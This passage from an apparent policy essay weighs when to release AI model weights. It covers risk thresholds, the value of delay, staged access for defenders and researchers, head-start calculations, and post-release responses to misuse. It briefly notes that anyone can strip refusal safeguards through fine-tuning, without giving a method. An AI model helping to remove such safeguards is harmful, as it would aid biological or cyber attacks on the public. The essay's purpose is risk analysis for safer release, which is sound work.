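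Righetti, for example, estimates that if a trial showed AI letting an extra 10% of graduates make an influenza-like virus, and there was also evidence that it helps plan an attack, the expected harm would be about $100 billion a year. That would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. A developer could therefore agree in advance to stop if a laboratory trial showed a much smaller effect.

The EU's code of practice also requires companies that sign it to set clear, measurable limits for each systemic risk and explain how those limits guide their decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

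A fixed limit can still lead to a worse decision than a rough estimate of harms and benefits. Suppose a regulator forbids any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by more than 0.001. The weak model passes and the strong one fails in every row of the first table, including the row where effective law makes the strong model's release worth $20 million a year. But the limit also stops a developer from releasing the strong model because it has safeguards, only for somebody to remove them a month later. That protection seems worth some lost benefits when the possible harm is an epidemic. For harms that society can absorb and repair, such as ordinary fraud, weighing harms against benefits is more reasonable, because a strict limit would forbid many useful models to prevent modest losses.

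### What waiting is worth

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so waiting is valuable if the developer is likely to learn something in the meantime. Suppose a model will matter for five years, and its developer thinks it is equally likely to be the weak or the strong one in the first table. Publishing it now would bring an average of $7.5 million a year, or $37.5 million in total.

If the developer instead spends the first year finding out whether the model is weak or strong, it can publish a weak model for the remaining four years or keep a strong one closed. The average result is $110 million. The developer loses a year of benefits if the model is weak, but avoids five years of losses if it is strong. The $60 million includes only benefits that no other form of access would give, so a monitored service could still provide the model's other benefits during that first year.

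Economists call this option value. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) similarly analyses the timing of AI releases as a series of choices that companies can reverse only at a cost. The value of waiting comes entirely from what the developer learns or what defenders do in the meantime. If the developer learns nothing new and defences don't improve during the year, the developer has given up $7.5 million. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore name the test or repair work it makes time for.

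Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model delays only those who can't get a similar ability elsewhere. An intelligence agency may be able to steal weights, copy a hosted model or use a foreign one, while the operators of a small town's water system may have no such options.

In Commey's illustration, well-resourced attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the model, and ordinary defenders need 1.43. If their chance of finding one stays constant over time, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders have one after a year. Publishing the model at that point would give the ability to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. The result reverses if attackers take five years on average and defenders eight months, because publication would then give the ability to a share of attackers about 3.7 times as large as the share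 of defenders.

This is a good argument against withholding a model merely because a hostile state might want it, but a weaker one for publishing, because casual criminals have few substitutes and gain almost the whole ability from a release. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumed conditions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31.3%, keeping the model under the provider's control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on which conditions one considers plausible. With a wider range of assumptions, keeping control came out best in 32.3% of cases. Keeping control came out best in 2.5% of cases when the amount of casual misuse was in its lowest quarter and in 38.2% when it was in its highest.

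*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) finds stronger support for early access. It models a laboratory, a defender and an attacker, and the laboratory chooses to give the defender a head start in 80–95% of simulations. The reason is that defenders have to build and test a patch, so an equal improvement in AI helps them less than it helps attackers. The exact percentages are hard to trust because the inputs were elicited from language models. The reasoning about patches is more convincing, since it matches what happens when companies try to fix large numbers of flaws.

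### Opening access in stages

Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages, choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. First, defenders use the model through a service to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it on the company's machines, and vetted researchers can study its internal workings. Next, the public gets monitored access. The company may then publish the weights, though it stresses that the process need not end that way. It says it has not yet worked out what evidence should open each stage, how much uncertainty to accept, what should stop the process, or how to measure whether society is ready.

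Commey would tie early access to milestones instead of a date: tested patches, protection for important systems and the open-source software they depend on, and help for organisations that couldn't otherwise install the fixes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would give the widest access only to models that have passed tests for dangerous abilities and whose safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. Applied strictly, the fine-tuning condition would block even weak models, since anyone can remove refusals. A better condition would be passing a worst-case test.

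The last two columns below combine these ideas with the evidence on safeguards and uplift.

| Stage | What it can achieve | Evidence for going further | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders use a hosted model | They repair weaknesses before attackers find them | Fixes are running on the systems most at risk | Flaws pile up faster than people can repair them |
| Vetted defenders fine-tune it | They build tools that detect and block attacks | Further training adds little dangerous ability | A small training run adds a lot |
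| Vetted researchers study its workings | They find out how the safeguards fail | The stripped model stays within the limit | Someone restores a dangerous ability cheaply |
| The public uses a monitored service | The developer sees how people use and misuse it | Serious misuse is rare, and many users need the weights themselves | A serious incident, or many banned users returning |
| Anyone downloads the weights | People gain privacy, control and permanence | None needed | Stopping is no longer possible |

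Each stage informs a different part of the sum. Fine-tuning and research show how large r and s₁ could become, while early repairs lower s₁ because an exploit fails against patched software. The monitored service shows roughly how many people attempt misuse, though it will miss criminals who avoid it because it is monitored. The developer has to investigate separately how well the law works in countries that the service doesn't cover, since none of the stages reveals this.

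The right length for the first stage depends on how quickly defenders work. In Commey's model, the chance that protection is in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out is:

chance of a useful head start = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × t))

Here d is the rate at which defenders finish installing protection, a is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, both per year, and t is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time, and making it unlimited would barely raise that chance. If defenders need three months and attackers a year, a six-month head start works 73% of the time, and the two weeks that Z.ai gave its partners would work about 14% of the time. Paying for faster repairs can therefore improve the odds more than extending the head start.

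Releases have varied widely in speed. OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish its largest version, while Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after opening its hosted service. Eleven days may be enough to notice a glaring fault, but most organisations take longer to install a patch. Kimi K3's size also gave some protection, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it.

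The weights can leak during the research stage if researchers receive a copy. Özcan and colleagues suggest rules like those of the UK Biobank, a medical database that admits only trusted researchers and holds them to security standards. Alternatively, researchers could work in a closed environment on the developer's machines without receiving the weights. The developer could then still stop the release, though critics may reasonably worry about which researchers it lets in.

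Good results never prove that the next stage is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A developer should therefore decide beforehand how much remaining risk it would accept, and stay at the current stage if its tests can't rule out a greater risk.

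The developer should also reopen the decision when circumstances change. Commey's list of such changes includes new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, the removal of safeguards and a failure to install promised protections. A rival's release may make publication less harmful, because attackers already have a substitute, whereas cheaper computing may make it more harmful by bringing in many more attackers. Tse and colleagues would also have the developer repeat the affected tests whenever it changes the training data, the later training, the tools the model can use or the form of release.

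A developer that has promised weights by a certain date will find it embarrassing to withhold them. Publishing the conditions for release in advance, without a date, makes withholding them easier and lets outsiders check whether the developer followed those conditions. Someone other than the developer should ideally confirm that the conditions are met, because money can distort the decision in either direction. As Commey points out, a company that earns subscriptions from a closed model may restrict it for too long, while one that wants its model to become an industry standard may release it too early and leave others to bear the harm from misuse.

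### If a published model proves dangerous

Tse and colleagues expect hosting sites, other developers and defenders to handle most of the response once the weights are out. Hosting sites can remove the model or require identification from people who download it. Researchers can trace which published models descend from it, sometimes by using a modified copy's weights to identify its origin. The developer can also watch for misuse of similar closed models, which may reveal what people are doing with the open one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* stresses that test results for a model do not carry over to its derivatives, so testing only the original isn't enough.

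These measures can make a real difference when harms are moderate. Releasing the strong model causes a net loss of $40 million a year. Suppose removals keep one attacker in ten from getting a copy, better policing cuts the share of attempts that the law fails to stop from 50% to 40%, and faster patching reduces the improvement in attackers' chances from 0.002 to 0.0016. The added harm then falls from $100 million to about $58 million, slightly less than the benefits. Any one of these improvements alone would leave the harm greater than the benefits.

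For this to work, the developer has to quickly tell software makers which kinds of flaw the model exploits and DNA suppliers which kinds of order to look for, preferably without a public announcement that would also teach attackers. Honest deployers need a corrected version and a clear reason to install it. The developer should also hold back stronger versions until it understands why its tests missed the danger, since those are the only weights it still controls.

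These measures would be far too weak for a model that makes an epidemic substantially more likely. Halving the number of capable attackers would still leave half the risk, and a single attacker could start an outbreak. Biosecurity experts already recommend more useful defences: screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early, and stockpiling protective equipment and treatments. These take years to put in place, so a developer that foresees such a danger needs them to be ready before it releases the weights.
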